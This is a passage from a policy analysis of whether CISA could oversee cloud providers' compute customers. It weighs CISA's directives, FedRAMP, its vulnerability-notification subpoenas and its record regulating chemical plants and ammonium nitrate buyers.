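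On January 20, 2025, Benjamine Huffman, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended all memberships of DHS advisory committees in a memo that cited the "misuse of resources". The memo did not name the Board but covered it, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. The Board was then investigating how Salt Typhoon, another group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into nine American telecommunications companies, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. No statute protected the Board, so the memo was enough to stop its work. An overseer of cloud customers without statutory protection could be shut down as quickly, and providers would take that into account when deciding how much to spend on compliance.

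### Orders that reach the cloud through its federal customers

CISA can give orders about cloud services when a federal agency is the customer. Besides the binding operational directives, it can issue emergency directives in response to a serious threat. The law lets CISA address these to the head of an agency and apply them to any system that holds the agency's information, including one that another organization runs for the agency. A directive can therefore cover Microsoft's servers, although it is the agency that must comply.

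CISA used this power in April 2024 after a different intrusion at Microsoft. Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government has linked to Russian foreign intelligence, had stolen email from Microsoft's corporate accounts, including correspondence with federal agencies. Some of the stolen messages contained passwords or other login secrets. CISA's *ED 24-02* required affected agencies to reset exposed credentials, analyze the stolen correspondence by April 30 and report their progress, weekly in some cases. CISA thus learned which agencies had exposed passwords and how far each had got in replacing them.

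CISA could compel the affected agencies to clean up, but it relied on Microsoft, which the directive did not cover, to identify what they had lost. When CISA made the directive public, it said the required actions were "predicated on notification of exposed credentials by Microsoft". The company had promised to give agencies metadata, such as senders and dates, for the emails that contained secrets. It had also agreed to supply metadata for all the stolen federal correspondence if the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force, a group of agencies led by the FBI, asked for it.

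In December 2024 CISA turned to how agencies set up their own cloud accounts. Many breaches begin with a setting that someone left too loose, such as an old login method that skips the second check. CISA's *BOD 25-01* made civilian agencies apply a standard set of secure settings, at first only for Microsoft's office software, by June 20, 2025. Before that they had to:

- list every cloud tenant (a customer's own walled-off space within a shared service) and the office that owned it, by February 21
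- run CISA's software for comparing the settings with the standard, by April 25
- send the results to CISA, either through an automatic feed or every quarter

An agency could leave a setting unchanged and accept the risk, but it had to explain why. The directive also gave CISA an inventory of cloud accounts with named owners, updated every year. This is the closest thing CISA has to the customer list an overseer would need, but it comes from federal agencies and covers only their accounts. Microsoft did not have to file anything, and its other customers are not included.

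The most recent of the three came on June 10, 2026, when CISA (2026) replaced its 2021 directive on known exploited flaws and an older one on internet-facing systems. Under the new directive, BOD 26-04, agencies rank each flaw by whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether hackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it would give them total control. If all four are true, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in. The law firm Wiley called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

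Agencies must let CISA scan their internet-facing systems and must confirm every quarter which addresses and domain names they have exposed, so CISA can see which federal systems are open to attack. Scanning a cloud provider's addresses would not reveal who had rented the machines behind them. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that the directive does not bind contractors directly unless their contracts say so, though CISA told agencies to review those contracts.

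### FedRAMP, where an order can reach the company

These directives affect cloud companies mainly through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the security of cloud services so that each agency does not have to repeat the work. The White House budget office set up FedRAMP in 2011, and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency, runs it. A provider whose service loses its FedRAMP certification risks losing its federal customers.

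CISA helps set FedRAMP's requirements but doesn't run the program. FedRAMP has to align with CISA's guidance on protecting federal information, and the two work together while CISA is drafting a directive. FedRAMP then collects the providers' answers and passes them to the agencies, according to FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives*. If an incident might affect federal systems, the provider must report it to CISA and to the agencies that use the service. Mondaq's *Leveling Up* describes a more detailed proposal, which would have providers notify CISA whenever an incident compromised the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data.

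On the evening of February 25, 2026, this arrangement led to something close to a direct order. After CISA issued an emergency directive about flaws in Cisco equipment that manages network traffic, FedRAMP emailed every provider in its marketplace. FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to find the affected equipment, install the updates and report back, a deadline that FedRAMP said CISA had chosen. The instructions covered only equipment inside the "FedRAMP-authorized boundary", the part of a provider's systems that FedRAMP has approved for government use.

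Penalties for cloud providers have been growing. When FedRAMP demanded responses to another emergency directive by April 29, 2026, a provider that ignored the request faced a public notice that it was not following the rules. FedRAMP had planned to make its new rules on finding and fixing flaws compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until the start of 2028. Six days after CISA issued BOD 26-04, FedRAMP (2026) moved the start date up to December 7, 2026, and said it would revoke the certification of any service still not following the rules after March 7, 2027. On November 10 it announced that it would collect progress reports from providers, so it is not yet clear how many will meet the deadline.

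Advocates of CISA as an overseer could fairly cite this episode. Within a week of CISA's directive to federal agencies, cloud companies faced an earlier deadline with a real penalty, which Commerce never managed with its customer-verification rule. The comparison somewhat overstates CISA's achievement, because FedRAMP had been developing and testing the new rules since August 2025. Setting conditions on companies that want to sell to the government is also easier than regulating an industry, since a company that dislikes the conditions can give up the government's business.

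### DHS's 2024 framework for AI

DHS once addressed cloud companies as suppliers of compute for AI, in its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, published on November 14, 2024. It developed the framework with its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an advisory group that included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. The framework divided responsibilities among cloud and compute providers, AI developers, the owners of infrastructure such as power grids, civil society and government.

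Much of what DHS asked of the cloud and compute providers concerned their own security. It asked them to vet their hardware and software suppliers, control access to their systems and guard their data centers. It also encouraged them to monitor for anomalous activity and set up clear ways to report suspicious or harmful behavior. Such monitoring comes close to overseeing customers, because a provider that did it well would notice a customer using its chips in unusual ways.

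The framework was voluntary. DHS did not say how large a rental had to be before a provider should report it, and a provider that ignored the advice faced no penalty. Ten months earlier, Commerce had proposed compulsory reports on large training runs, so the two departments treated the same subject quite differently. The company executives who helped write the framework had presumably agreed to nothing they found very burdensome, so it was easy to endorse, and there is little reason to think it changed what they did. Huffman's January 2025 memo applied to all of DHS's advisory committees, so it presumably ended the AI board's memberships too.

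### The provider's other customers

Suppose a company rents ten thousand chips from a provider that also hosts email for the Labor Department. CISA could find out which of the department's security settings were too loose, and whether the provider had updated its network equipment in the part of its cloud the department uses. CISA would have no record of the company renting the chips. Many providers keep separate federal and commercial environments, so FedRAMP advises agencies to check which version of a service they are using. The company would almost certainly be in the commercial environment.

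Even the government's central inventory of cloud services would not help CISA oversee the cloud companies' other customers. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025), from the White House budget office, describes feeding FedRAMP's data into agencies' annual security reporting to compile a list of the cloud services they use. That list covers only what the government buys, so although CISA's access to data on federal cloud use improves every year, it doesn't show what everyone else buys from the same companies.

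Through this work, CISA staff have learned how a provider issues login tokens and what its logs record, and some of them reproduced most of a state-backed attack in a test account. That knowledge would help them judge whether a provider's program for detecting abuse is effective, as Commerce's proposal would have required someone to do. It would help less in spotting a customer training a dangerous model, because the customer could do so without breaking into anything or triggering a security alert. The evidence would be in the customer's contracts, its payments and how heavily it used the chips.

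Congress could use the government's buying power to require any cloud company that sells to federal agencies to verify all its customers. It set a similar condition in Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act, which bars agencies from contracting with companies that rely on certain Huawei or ZTE equipment, even in parts of their business unrelated to the government. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would probably comply rather than give up their federal contracts. The requirement would need a new law, since FedRAMP's present conditions concern the services that agencies use, and it would not apply to providers with no federal customers.

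## CISA's subpoena power to identify owners of vulnerable devices

Since 2021, CISA has had one power to make a service provider identify a customer. It can issue an administrative subpoena, a legal demand for records that needs no prior approval from a judge, to find out who owns a vulnerable device on the internet. Congress granted this power so that CISA could warn the owner. An agency overseeing cloud customers would also need names from providers, but often because it had doubts about the customers.

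### Why CISA asked for the power

CISA analysts look for industrial equipment that anyone on the internet can reach, such as the controllers that run pumps and valves. They can see a device's internet address but often can't tell who owns the device. The internet provider that assigned the address knows, but the Stored Communications Act generally bars both internet and cloud providers from identifying their customers to the government without legal process.

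In 2019 CISA asked Congress for subpoena power. Its director at the time, Christopher Krebs, told a security conference that the power would be "a game changer" for protecting sensitive industrial systems, according to Defense Daily. While some people worried about privacy, Nextgov's *Why CISA wants subpoena authority to probe cyber risks* (2019) reports that Krebs said CISA would use the power only to contact vulnerable operators of critical infrastructure. Another CISA official, Jeanette Manfra, pointed out that many agencies already had administrative subpoenas. *Senate Report 116-242*, on an early version of the subpoena bill, also gives the purpose as warning owners.

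Congress gave CISA this power in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021. Unlike the 2015 information-sharing law, the provision has no expiry date.

### From an exposed device to a warning

Suppose a CISA analyst finds a controller of a kind that water companies use, with a known flaw. The analyst first scores how serious the risk is and tries to identify the owner without a subpoena. If that fails, the analyst writes a subpoena request explaining why the controller probably belongs to critical infrastructure and is not a personal device. The analyst's branch chief, CISA's lawyers and its privacy office review the request.

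CISA must then coordinate with the Justice Department to avoid disturbing a criminal investigation. Under CISA's *Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Function* (2023), an internal directive, staff check every request with the FBI and follow up if it hasn't answered within 72 hours. An authorized official then signs the subpoena digitally. Without a valid signature it has no force, which makes it harder for a fraudster to pose as CISA and collect customers' names.

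The provider looks up the account and sends CISA the details, and the law protects the provider from being sued for doing so. If the provider refuses, CISA cannot fine it, but its director can ask the Attorney General to enforce the subpoena in court.

CISA must tell the owner about the subpoena and the flaw within seven days of learning the owner's identity. According to CISA's *Subpoena Process*, the notice includes a statement that the owner doesn't have to respond. The owner doesn't have to fix the flaw either, though CISA's *Responding to Notice of a Subpoena* encourages owners to do so. CISA staff then check Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to see whether the device is still visible. For at least six months, they keep contacting owners whose devices still seem vulnerable.

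### The limits Congress set

The limits are in a section of the U.S. Code titled *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*:

- The device must do industrial, commercial, scientific or governmental work related to critical infrastructure. Phones, home computers and home routers do not count.
- CISA must have found a specific flaw and been unable to identify the owner.
- One subpoena can cover at most 20 devices.
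- CISA must delete personal information within six months unless the person agrees otherwise. If the device turns out to have nothing to do with critical infrastructure, CISA must destroy the nonpublic information as soon as it has notified the owner.
- CISA may use the information only for cybersecurity. It may not give it to another agency for any other purpose, except to enforce the subpoena.

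Congress also restricted which records CISA can subpoena. The Stored Communications Act lists six kinds of basic customer record that the government can obtain by subpoena. CISA can obtain only four: the customer's name, address, length and type of service, and telephone or subscriber number, which includes a temporary internet address. Congress left out connection times and means of payment. CISA didn't need either to warn the owner of a faulty controller, but both would help an investigator verify a customer's identity.

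CISA generally may not reveal the owner's identity, even to other agencies. It can share the name with another agency after a cyber incident related to the same flaw, if that agency needs it to take law enforcement or national security action or to help resolve the incident. The owner must usually consent, unless the other agency had already named it to CISA in connection with a suspected incident. Congress also specified that the provision does not let any federal agency write new cybersecurity rules for private infrastructure.

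### How CISA has used it

CISA issued its first two subpoenas in the spring of 2021 and would not say which companies had received them, CyberScoop reported. Later that year Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, told a House hearing that the agency had issued more than 35, according to SC Media's *Easterly details how CISA has used its subpoena power*. CISA (2023) counted 47 for the full year, including 11 sent on December 30. The annual number more than doubled in 2022, according to CISA's *CY2022 Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Year in Review* (2023).

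| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoenas issued | 47 | 122 | no figure | no figure |
| Devices the subpoenas covered | 221 | 544 | no figure | no figure |
| Infrastructure owners notified | 67 | 177 | no figure | no figure |
| Devices belonging to those owners | 155 | 423 | no figure | no figure |
| Of these, apparently fixed | 103 | 116 | no figure | no figure |
| Devices CISA "identified and drove mitigation of" | – | – | over 690 | over 1,200 |

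The average subpoena covered fewer than five devices, well below the limit of 20. In 2021 most of the owners either didn't reply or only acknowledged the warning. Only two told CISA that they had fixed the flaw, but the scans suggested that 38 had fixed all their devices. Many companies evidently act on a warning without telling CISA.

About two-thirds of the notified devices appeared to be fixed in 2021, but only 27 percent did in 2022, when 109 of the 177 owners never replied. CISA did not explain the drop. These rates are rough, because a device can disappear from Shodan for reasons other than a repair. CISA moved the job of notifying owners to its regional offices in September 2022 and said that responses improved significantly in 2023.

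The 2022 figures also show how hard it is to judge a device from outside. CISA received answers about 492 devices, and 118 of them, nearly a quarter, turned out to be decoys set up to attract hackers or to belong to owners outside critical infrastructure. These mistakes did little harm, since the worst result was an unnecessary warning. A similar error rate would matter more if CISA were looking for customers to investigate.

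The law requires CISA to publish a report every year with the number of subpoenas, the number of owners notified and their responses. CISA did so for 2021 and 2022 but does not appear to have published a separate report for any later year. Its *2023 Year In Review* and *2024 Year in Review* each contain one sentence on the subject, which gives the number of devices in the last row of the table. CISA did not make clear whether these are yearly figures or running totals, or how it confirmed the repairs. It may still send the full reports to Congress. Its *Administrative Subpoena Signature Resources* page, which helps providers check a subpoena's signature, was still online in September 2025, so CISA had presumably not ended the program.

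There is better evidence on how CISA handled the records, at least for the first year. Congress told the agency's privacy officer to review the program by January 1, 2022, but CISA's *Privacy Review of Administrative Subpoenas* (2022) is dated July 7. Privacy staff who did not do the day-to-day subpoena work checked all 70 requests that analysts began in 2021, including some that CISA issued later. They found that every request had a documented justification and that staff had deleted personal information on time.

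The reviewers found one weakness. CISA could keep a person's details for more than six months only if that person agreed, but staff had often obtained this agreement by telephone without recording it, so the reviewers had to interview colleagues to confirm that people had agreed. The program was small, and the office that reviewed it had helped to design it. Still, the review is evidence that CISA can collect customers' identities for a narrow purpose and follow strict rules for handling them. The review did not test CISA's defenses against a break-in, which would matter much more for a register of large compute customers.

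### What carries over to customers who rent compute

CISA can probably already use its subpoena power on a cloud provider. The statute does not require the subpoena to go to an internet provider, and CISA says the privacy law that the power was meant to overcome also covers remote computing services. If a water company ran its pump control panel on a rented server and left it exposed, CISA could apparently require the cloud provider to identify the customer.

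A company that rents ten thousand chips to train a model is much harder for CISA to identify than the owner of an exposed controller. CISA finds the controller's owner by starting with an internet address and asking for the name behind it. It would usually have no address for a large training run, because the customer doesn't need to expose any of its machines to the public. An overseer would need to ask a provider who its largest customers are, but the subpoena lets CISA ask who is behind a particular device.

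If CISA did find a security flaw in one of the company's rented servers and could show a link to critical infrastructure, it would learn the company's name and address, when the company opened its account and what type of service it used. The type of service might show that the company was renting AI chips. CISA would not learn how many chips it rented or who owned it, so a foreign developer could hide behind an American front company. Commerce's proposal would at least have had providers ask about owners.

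CISA would then have seven days to tell the customer about the subpoena. That makes sense when the customer is a utility with a faulty controller, because the purpose is to warn it quickly. But if CISA suspected the customer of wrongdoing, the notice would give the customer time to move its work to another provider. CISA also couldn't give the name to BIS to check whether the customer was evading the chip rules, because that isn't a cybersecurity purpose.

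The program's smooth running does not show that providers would accept a broader one, because an internet provider has little reason to resist a subpoena that helps its own customer. Even so, 21 of the 2022 subpoenas, covering 52 devices, were unanswered at the end of the year, though CISA may have sent some of them only shortly before. Neither annual report mentions a court case. A cloud provider that had to hand over details of a customer under suspicion could lose a very large contract, and the customer's lawyers would probably challenge the subpoena.

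The number of subpoenas is less of an obstacle. CISA issued 122 in 2022, with several layers of review for each, and probably fewer customers than that train models above 10^26 operations. But judging whether a company's account of its training run is true takes much more work than finding a utility's telephone number.

### What Congress would have to change

For CISA to use this power to oversee compute customers, Congress would have to rewrite most of it. It would need to let CISA issue subpoenas without first finding a security flaw, either when a customer's use of compute passed a threshold or when CISA had reasonable grounds to suspect misuse. Congress would also have to expand the list of records CISA can demand. Adding payment details and connection times would be fairly simple, since the government can already obtain them with other federal subpoenas under the Stored Communications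 Act. Ownership records and the number of chips a customer used are not on that Act's list. The government would generally need a court order or a warrant to get them, so Congress would have to make an exception.

Congress would also have to weaken or remove several of the protections for owners that it included when it granted the power. CISA would need to be able to delay notifying the customer, and it might need to stop the provider from tipping the customer off. It would also need permission to share names with BIS and to keep them for longer than six months, since a customer could spread a training run over a longer period. Civil liberties groups would have good reason to oppose these changes without something in return, such as approval by a judge.

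Even a much broader subpoena power would only help CISA with questions it already knew to ask. To find customers it had never heard of, CISA would need providers to report large rentals regularly, as Commerce proposed, and could then use subpoenas to follow up on missing or doubtful reports. Congress gave CISA a similar follow-up power in CIRCIA, which separately lets it subpoena companies that do not answer its questions about a cyber incident.

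Congress would do better to give CISA any power to investigate cloud customers through a new law than to expand its existing subpoena power. CISA obtained the subpoena power by promising to use it only to warn people, and most of the owners it contacted in 2022 still did not reply. If CISA also used its subpoenas to investigate suspicious customers, even fewer owners would probably reply.

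## CISA's record as a regulator: chemical plants and fertilizer buyers

CISA has been a regulator in the ordinary sense only once, when it inherited a DHS program that inspected private chemical plants, ordered improvements and fined companies that refused. It ran that program until the law expired in July 2023. In 2007 Congress also told DHS to register and screen everyone who bought or sold ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that bombers have used as an explosive, but that program has never started. Of everything Congress has given CISA to do, the fertilizer program looks most like Commerce's plan for cloud customers.

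### From declaration to fine

Congress passed the chemical security law in 2006 because it feared terrorists would release poison gas from a plant or steal the ingredients for a weapon. DHS issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in April 2007 and later added a list of 322 chemicals, each with a threshold amount at which owners had to declare it. The threshold was 10,000 pounds for butane, which is flammable, but 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, a toxic gas that a thief could use as a weapon.

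Concentrated hydrogen peroxide has many industrial uses and also goes into homemade explosives. According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2023), a distributor that received more than the listed amount had 60 days to declare it in an online survey called a Top-Screen, even if it planned to keep the chemical only briefly. CISA then used a computer model to estimate the harm an attack could do. It either placed the site in one of four high-risk tiers or told the owner that the program did not cover it.

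A distributor in one of the tiers had to assess its weak points and write a security plan that met 18 standards, on subjects such as fences, cyber defenses and staff checks. The distributor chose the measures, and DHS could not reject a plan just because it lacked a particular one. Officials reviewed the plan, checked it against the site in person, and then approved it or sent it back. After approval, inspectors came every year or two to check that the distributor was following the plan.

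CISA normally fined a company only after it missed the deadline in an order. The fine was $5,000 to $10,000 a day for a serious security gap and $1,000 to $2,000 a day for a minor one. A company that ignored the Top-Screen got a warning 14 days before the deadline, a $2,000 fine the day after it, another $10,000 a month later, and then $2,000 a day from the 61st day. The legal maximum was well above CISA's own scale, at $35,486 a day in the edition of the regulation on FindLaw, a legal reference site. CISA could also order a plant to stop operating.

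Murray (2023), in *State of Chemical Security*, a presentation she gave as head of the program a month after it ended, counted 14,105 inspections and 108 enforcement actions since 2008. (CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Monthly Statistics* lists about 15,500 inspections.) Murray did not give a total for the fines. More than 45,000 sites had registered, of which about 3,200 were high-risk. Enforcement was rare, at fewer than one action for every hundred inspections, but about 35 percent of compliance inspections ended with the company fixing something on the spot or CISA requiring it to act.

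CISA could rely on persuasion partly because plant owners also don't want their chemicals stolen. Cloud providers have less of a stake in verifying their customers, and fines the size of CISA's would do little to change that. At $10,000 a day, a provider would owe less than $4 million a year, which is small compared with a $50 million compute contract.

The sequence also depended on owners declaring what they held. In April 2013 a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people. The depot stored many tons of ammonium nitrate, far above the threshold, but the company had never filed a Top-Screen, so DHS had not assessed the site. A compute regulator would get its information from cloud providers instead of their customers, but it would likewise not know about a small provider that never registered.

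### Vetting staff and knowing customers

One of the 18 standards required companies to check the backgrounds of employees, contractors and visitors who could enter sensitive areas of a plant without an escort, including whether they had terrorist ties. Companies could look up criminal records themselves, but they had no access to the government's terrorist watch list, so DHS had to check the names.

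DHS took eight years to start this vetting. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it collects this kind of information. DHS requested approval, withdrew the request, and had not filed another as of January 2013, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Vetting began in December 2015 for the highest-risk plants and in July 2019 for the rest. An agency that wanted regular reports on compute customers would need the same approval.

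Companies could comply in four ways. They could send names to DHS, rely on the vetting that DHS did for its other programs, scan a transport worker's identity card electronically, or look at a badge from a federal program that checks for terrorist ties. CISA thought the last option gave less security, because a guard may not notice that a badge is expired or forged.

The vetting cost only about $500,000 a year, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 GAO audit. DHS told the auditors that it had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watch list, which comes to roughly $300,000 per match. It is hard to say whether that was good value. Thirteen is very few, but one person inside a plant could do enormous harm, and the checks probably deterred people who expected to fail. DHS did not say what became of the 13.

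Screening compute customers would be easier in one way, because a cloud provider can check them against a public list without sending their names to the government. Commerce publishes this Entity List of foreign companies that need a license to receive American technology. Officials would need to see names mainly to catch customers on no public list, such as a front company known only to the intelligence agencies.

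Plants also had to guard against thieves who posed as customers. DHS's 2009 guidance on the standards suggested a written "know your customer" program, in which the seller would confirm that the delivery address was a real business, look into the buyer's finances, avoid cash sales and ask what the chemical was for. These checks resemble the ones Commerce wanted from cloud providers. They also addressed the main risk, since by 2023 nearly three-quarters of the high-risk sites were covered because of possible theft or diversion.

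But companies could meet the standard in other ways. Inspectors could ask whether a company had a procedure for checking buyers, but the sellers kept the buyers' names, and CISA did not build a list of them. The chemical program did not control sales or transfers (Occupational Health & Safety, *DHS Setting Up Ammonium Nitrate Regulatory Program*, 2008).

### Eight years to get through the first plans

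The program began badly. DHS spent about $442 million on it from fiscal year 2007 through 2012, yet by November 2011 it had not approved a single security plan. That month the program's director described the problems in an internal memo, which leaked to the press in December. The office could not hire people with the right skills, its review process was too complicated, and it had not yet worked out how to conduct compliance inspections.

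Congress let companies choose their own security measures, which contributed to the delay. A reviewer had to judge whether a plant's particular mix of fences, guards and cameras was good enough, and DHS had written no guidance on how to do that. Reviewers therefore used the 18 standards as a checklist, contrary to the law's intent. DHS then tried having specialists in chemicals, cyber security and physical security read each plan one after another, with one person doing the final quality check on thousands of plans. In July 2012 it put the specialists in teams that read plans together, and began sending flawed plans back immediately with an offer of a visit.

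Commerce's proposal would require similar judgments about providers' identity checks and abuse programs, so an agency overseeing cloud customers would need to write guidance for its reviewers before the first submissions arrived.

DHS also put some plants in the wrong tier. In February 2011 contractors warned that the model for chemical releases contained incorrect data. DHS lowered the rating of about 250 sites and later removed about 100 of them from the program. The model also left out what owners reported about their own security, because officials had seen owners both overstate and understate it. A customer's estimate of the size of its own training run would pose the same problem, though the provider's usage records could be used to check it.

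DHS approved 18 plans in the second half of 2012. GAO calculated that, at 30 to 40 plans a month, DHS would need another seven to nine years to approve the remaining 3,120 or so. DHS moved faster than that. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* reported that DHS had approved 1,526 plans by February 2015, covering about 43 percent of the regulated sites. Two months later, GAO estimated that DHS would need only 9 to 12 months for the last 900. GAO also found that DHS had no documented procedure for dealing with sites that broke their approved plans. By June 2023, 3,070 of the 3,242 covered sites had an approved plan.

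DHS did learn to run the program, but it took more than eight years to work through the first plans. A threshold for AI training would almost certainly be out of date much sooner than that. Delays in individual cases would matter too. In 2013 DHS's inspector general found that sites in the two riskiest tiers had waited 4.8 months on average for a rating, and one had waited a year. A developer could start and finish a large training run in that time.

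### Industry's support and the end of the program

In 2013, trade associations gave GAO mixed views on how well DHS was communicating with them. Ten years later, the industry was lobbying to keep the program. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) urged the Senate to restore it, and the American Chemistry Council, the largest chemical trade group, called on Congress to "get back to work immediately", according to Bulk Transporter. The House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension.

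CISA had earned some of this support by making more than 10,000 visits just to help companies comply. Companies also had their own reasons, since most had already paid for their security measures and only the government could check names against the watch list. Established companies may benefit from rules that new competitors find expensive.

For the 2026 audit, GAO interviewed six companies, three trade associations and the industry's coordinating council. They said that long relationships with their CISA contacts had let them discuss weaknesses candidly without fear of sanctions. This is probably the best evidence that companies might go on confiding in CISA if it became a regulator of cloud providers. But the sample is small, and GAO began the audit in 2025, when CISA could no longer fine anyone. Cloud providers would also be admitting to a different kind of failure. A chemical company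 can repair a broken alarm the same week, but a provider that accepted a false name may already have helped a foreign developer train a model.

Senator Rand Paul, who has also held up the 2015 sharing law, blocked a quick vote on the extension in July 2023. He said that the program burdened businesses, kept new ones out of the industry and duplicated other agencies' work. He had a point about duplication, since Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) notes that GAO had compared the program with eight other federal ones and found some overlapping requirements in six. Paul predicted that "nobody will notice" when the program ended, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.

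The law expired days later, and CISA had to cancel inspections, stop checking names and tell owners they no longer had to follow their plans. Murray estimated that every month without the program meant 160 missed inspections and 9,000 new people whom nobody had vetted. CISA told GAO in 2026 that it had not assessed how the lapse affected security, and GAO could not use the program's old data to measure the effect because CISA no longer kept them in a reliable form.

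Only ChemLock remains, a free and voluntary service that CISA began as a pilot in 2021. It offers site assessments, training and exercises to any business with dangerous chemicals. ChemLock has shrunk too, because the number of CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year, and the agency has stopped most on-site assessments.

GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have their staff vetted voluntarily. DHS refused in August 2026, saying that collecting such sensitive personal information would raise legal, privacy and resource problems. CISA had done the vetting for about $500,000 a year, and the companies GAO interviewed called its loss their most significant challenge. DHS still did not want to handle the personal data without a law requiring it, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that CISA will check cloud customers.

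### The fertilizer rule that never arrived

In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made largely of ammonium nitrate, killing 168 people. In December 2007 Congress told DHS to regulate sales of the chemical and to issue a final rule within a year. DHS asked for the public's views in October 2008 and published a proposed rule, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, in August 2011.

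Under the proposal, a farmer who wanted a truckload of the fertilizer would first apply to DHS for a registration number. DHS would check the applicant against the terrorist database and generally answer within 72 hours, according to *DHS Issues Ammonium Nitrate NPRM* (2011), a post on a chemical security blog. The seller would confirm the farmer's identity and registration before the sale and keep a record of it for two years. Sellers would also have to register and report any theft or loss. The rule would not have covered packages under 25 pounds, cold packs, or mixtures containing less than 30 percent ammonium nitrate, according to Chemical Processing's *DHS Publishes Ammonium Nitrate NPRM*.

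Commerce later chose the same two-year period for cloud records, but it left providers to decide whether they knew who a customer was. DHS would have made that decision itself for every fertilizer buyer. Small rural dealers would not have had to investigate their buyers, and DHS would have caught people whose names were only on a secret list. But DHS would have had to maintain a national register of buyers and answer applications within days, and any backlog would have delayed farmers in planting season.

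Industry objected mainly to the burden. The Fertilizer Institute, which represents producers, wholesalers and retailers, challenged the amount of information DHS wanted to collect, according to Chemical Processing's *The Fertilizer Institute Comments on the Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011). Farm Progress told readers to expect about two hours of registration and a payment every five years.

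DHS estimated the program's total cost at between $300 million and about $1 billion over ten years, with a middle figure of roughly $670 million, or $96 million a year. It did not put a money value on the benefits, according to the Mercatus Center, a research center that is generally skeptical of regulation. Farm Progress put the cost of the Oklahoma City bombing at $1.35 billion. At those figures, the program would have had to prevent one such attack about every 14 years to pay for itself. Nobody could show that it would, since a bomber could steal the fertilizer or use a different chemical.

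DHS held public meetings in late 2011, and then little happened in public for years. CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations* records that the agency released a Sandia National Laboratories technical report on the chemical in June 2019 and asked for comments. In August 2023 Murray expected a revised proposal the following month, but CISA does not appear to have published one. Almost nineteen years after Congress passed the law, there is still no final rule, and nobody has to register.

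The reasons for the stall are partly guesswork. DHS published the proposal in 2011, when the office that handled chemical security had yet to approve its first plan, so it was not ready for a larger job. Officials also had to decide which mixtures were dangerous enough to cover, and they were still taking comments on that technical question eight years later. Farmers and dealers, who have influential allies in Congress, would have borne the cost, while the benefit would have been preventing an attack that might never have happened anyway. DHS also already regulated large stocks of ammonium nitrate through the chemical program, which must have made a separate rule seem less urgent. Finally, Congress set no penalty for missing its deadline.

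### The 2024 break-in

From January 23 to 26, 2024, an intruder had access to the online system where chemical companies had filed their declarations and plans. The intruder got in through a flaw in a remote-access device made by the software company Ivanti. CISA had issued an alert about the flaw only days earlier, according to SecurityWeek. According to a CISA notice to companies, quoted by Security Affairs, the intruder installed a web shell, a small program for sending commands to a hacked machine, and used it several times over two days.

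CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* lists what the intruder may have seen: Top-Screens, vulnerability assessments, security plans, personnel vetting records, and user accounts. Together, a terrorist could learn from these files which plants held dangerous chemicals and how each one protected them. The vetting records covered people whose names companies submitted between December 2015 and July 2023. Each included a name, date of birth, and citizenship or gender, and some included passport numbers, according to SC Media.

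SecurityWeek reported that the breach might affect more than 100,000 people, which made it a "major incident" under federal law. Under government guidance, any breach of 100,000 or more people's personal data is major, so the reported number may show only that the breach passed that threshold. Murray counted 494,611 names that CISA had vetted by the time the program ended, so the true figure could be several times higher.

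CISA said it had found no evidence that the intruder copied any data or got beyond the Ivanti device, and that the files were encrypted. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because a theft can leave no trace. CISA was also slow to tell people. Reporters had the story in March, but CISA made its first official disclosure on June 20, according to TechTarget. That day, nearly five months after the break-in, CISA (2024) wrote to the people whose details companies had submitted.

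The breach should count against CISA's ability to keep records safe, though not decisively, because Commerce, its main rival for the job, had lost its own secretary's email to Chinese hackers only months before. The more useful lesson is to limit how long an agency keeps its files. The chemical program had ended six months before the intruder arrived, yet CISA still held nearly eight years of names. In the first year of the subpoena program, by contrast, staff kept to the six-month limit Congress had set. A law on cloud customers should therefore set deadlines for the overseer to destroy its records, including one that applies if the program ends. It would be safer still to leave most identity files with the providers and give the overseer only what it needs to choose which cases to examine.

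### Why one program began and the other did not

The same part of DHS was responsible for both programs, so the difference probably lies in the laws and the industries more than in the staff. For chemical plants, Congress let DHS issue an "interim final rule", which can take effect before the usual round of proposal and comment is complete. DHS published it within about six months. The fertilizer rule had to go through the ordinary process, which gave opponents a chance to object and DHS many chances to delay. CISA has also missed Congress's deadline for its CIRCIA rule on incident reports.

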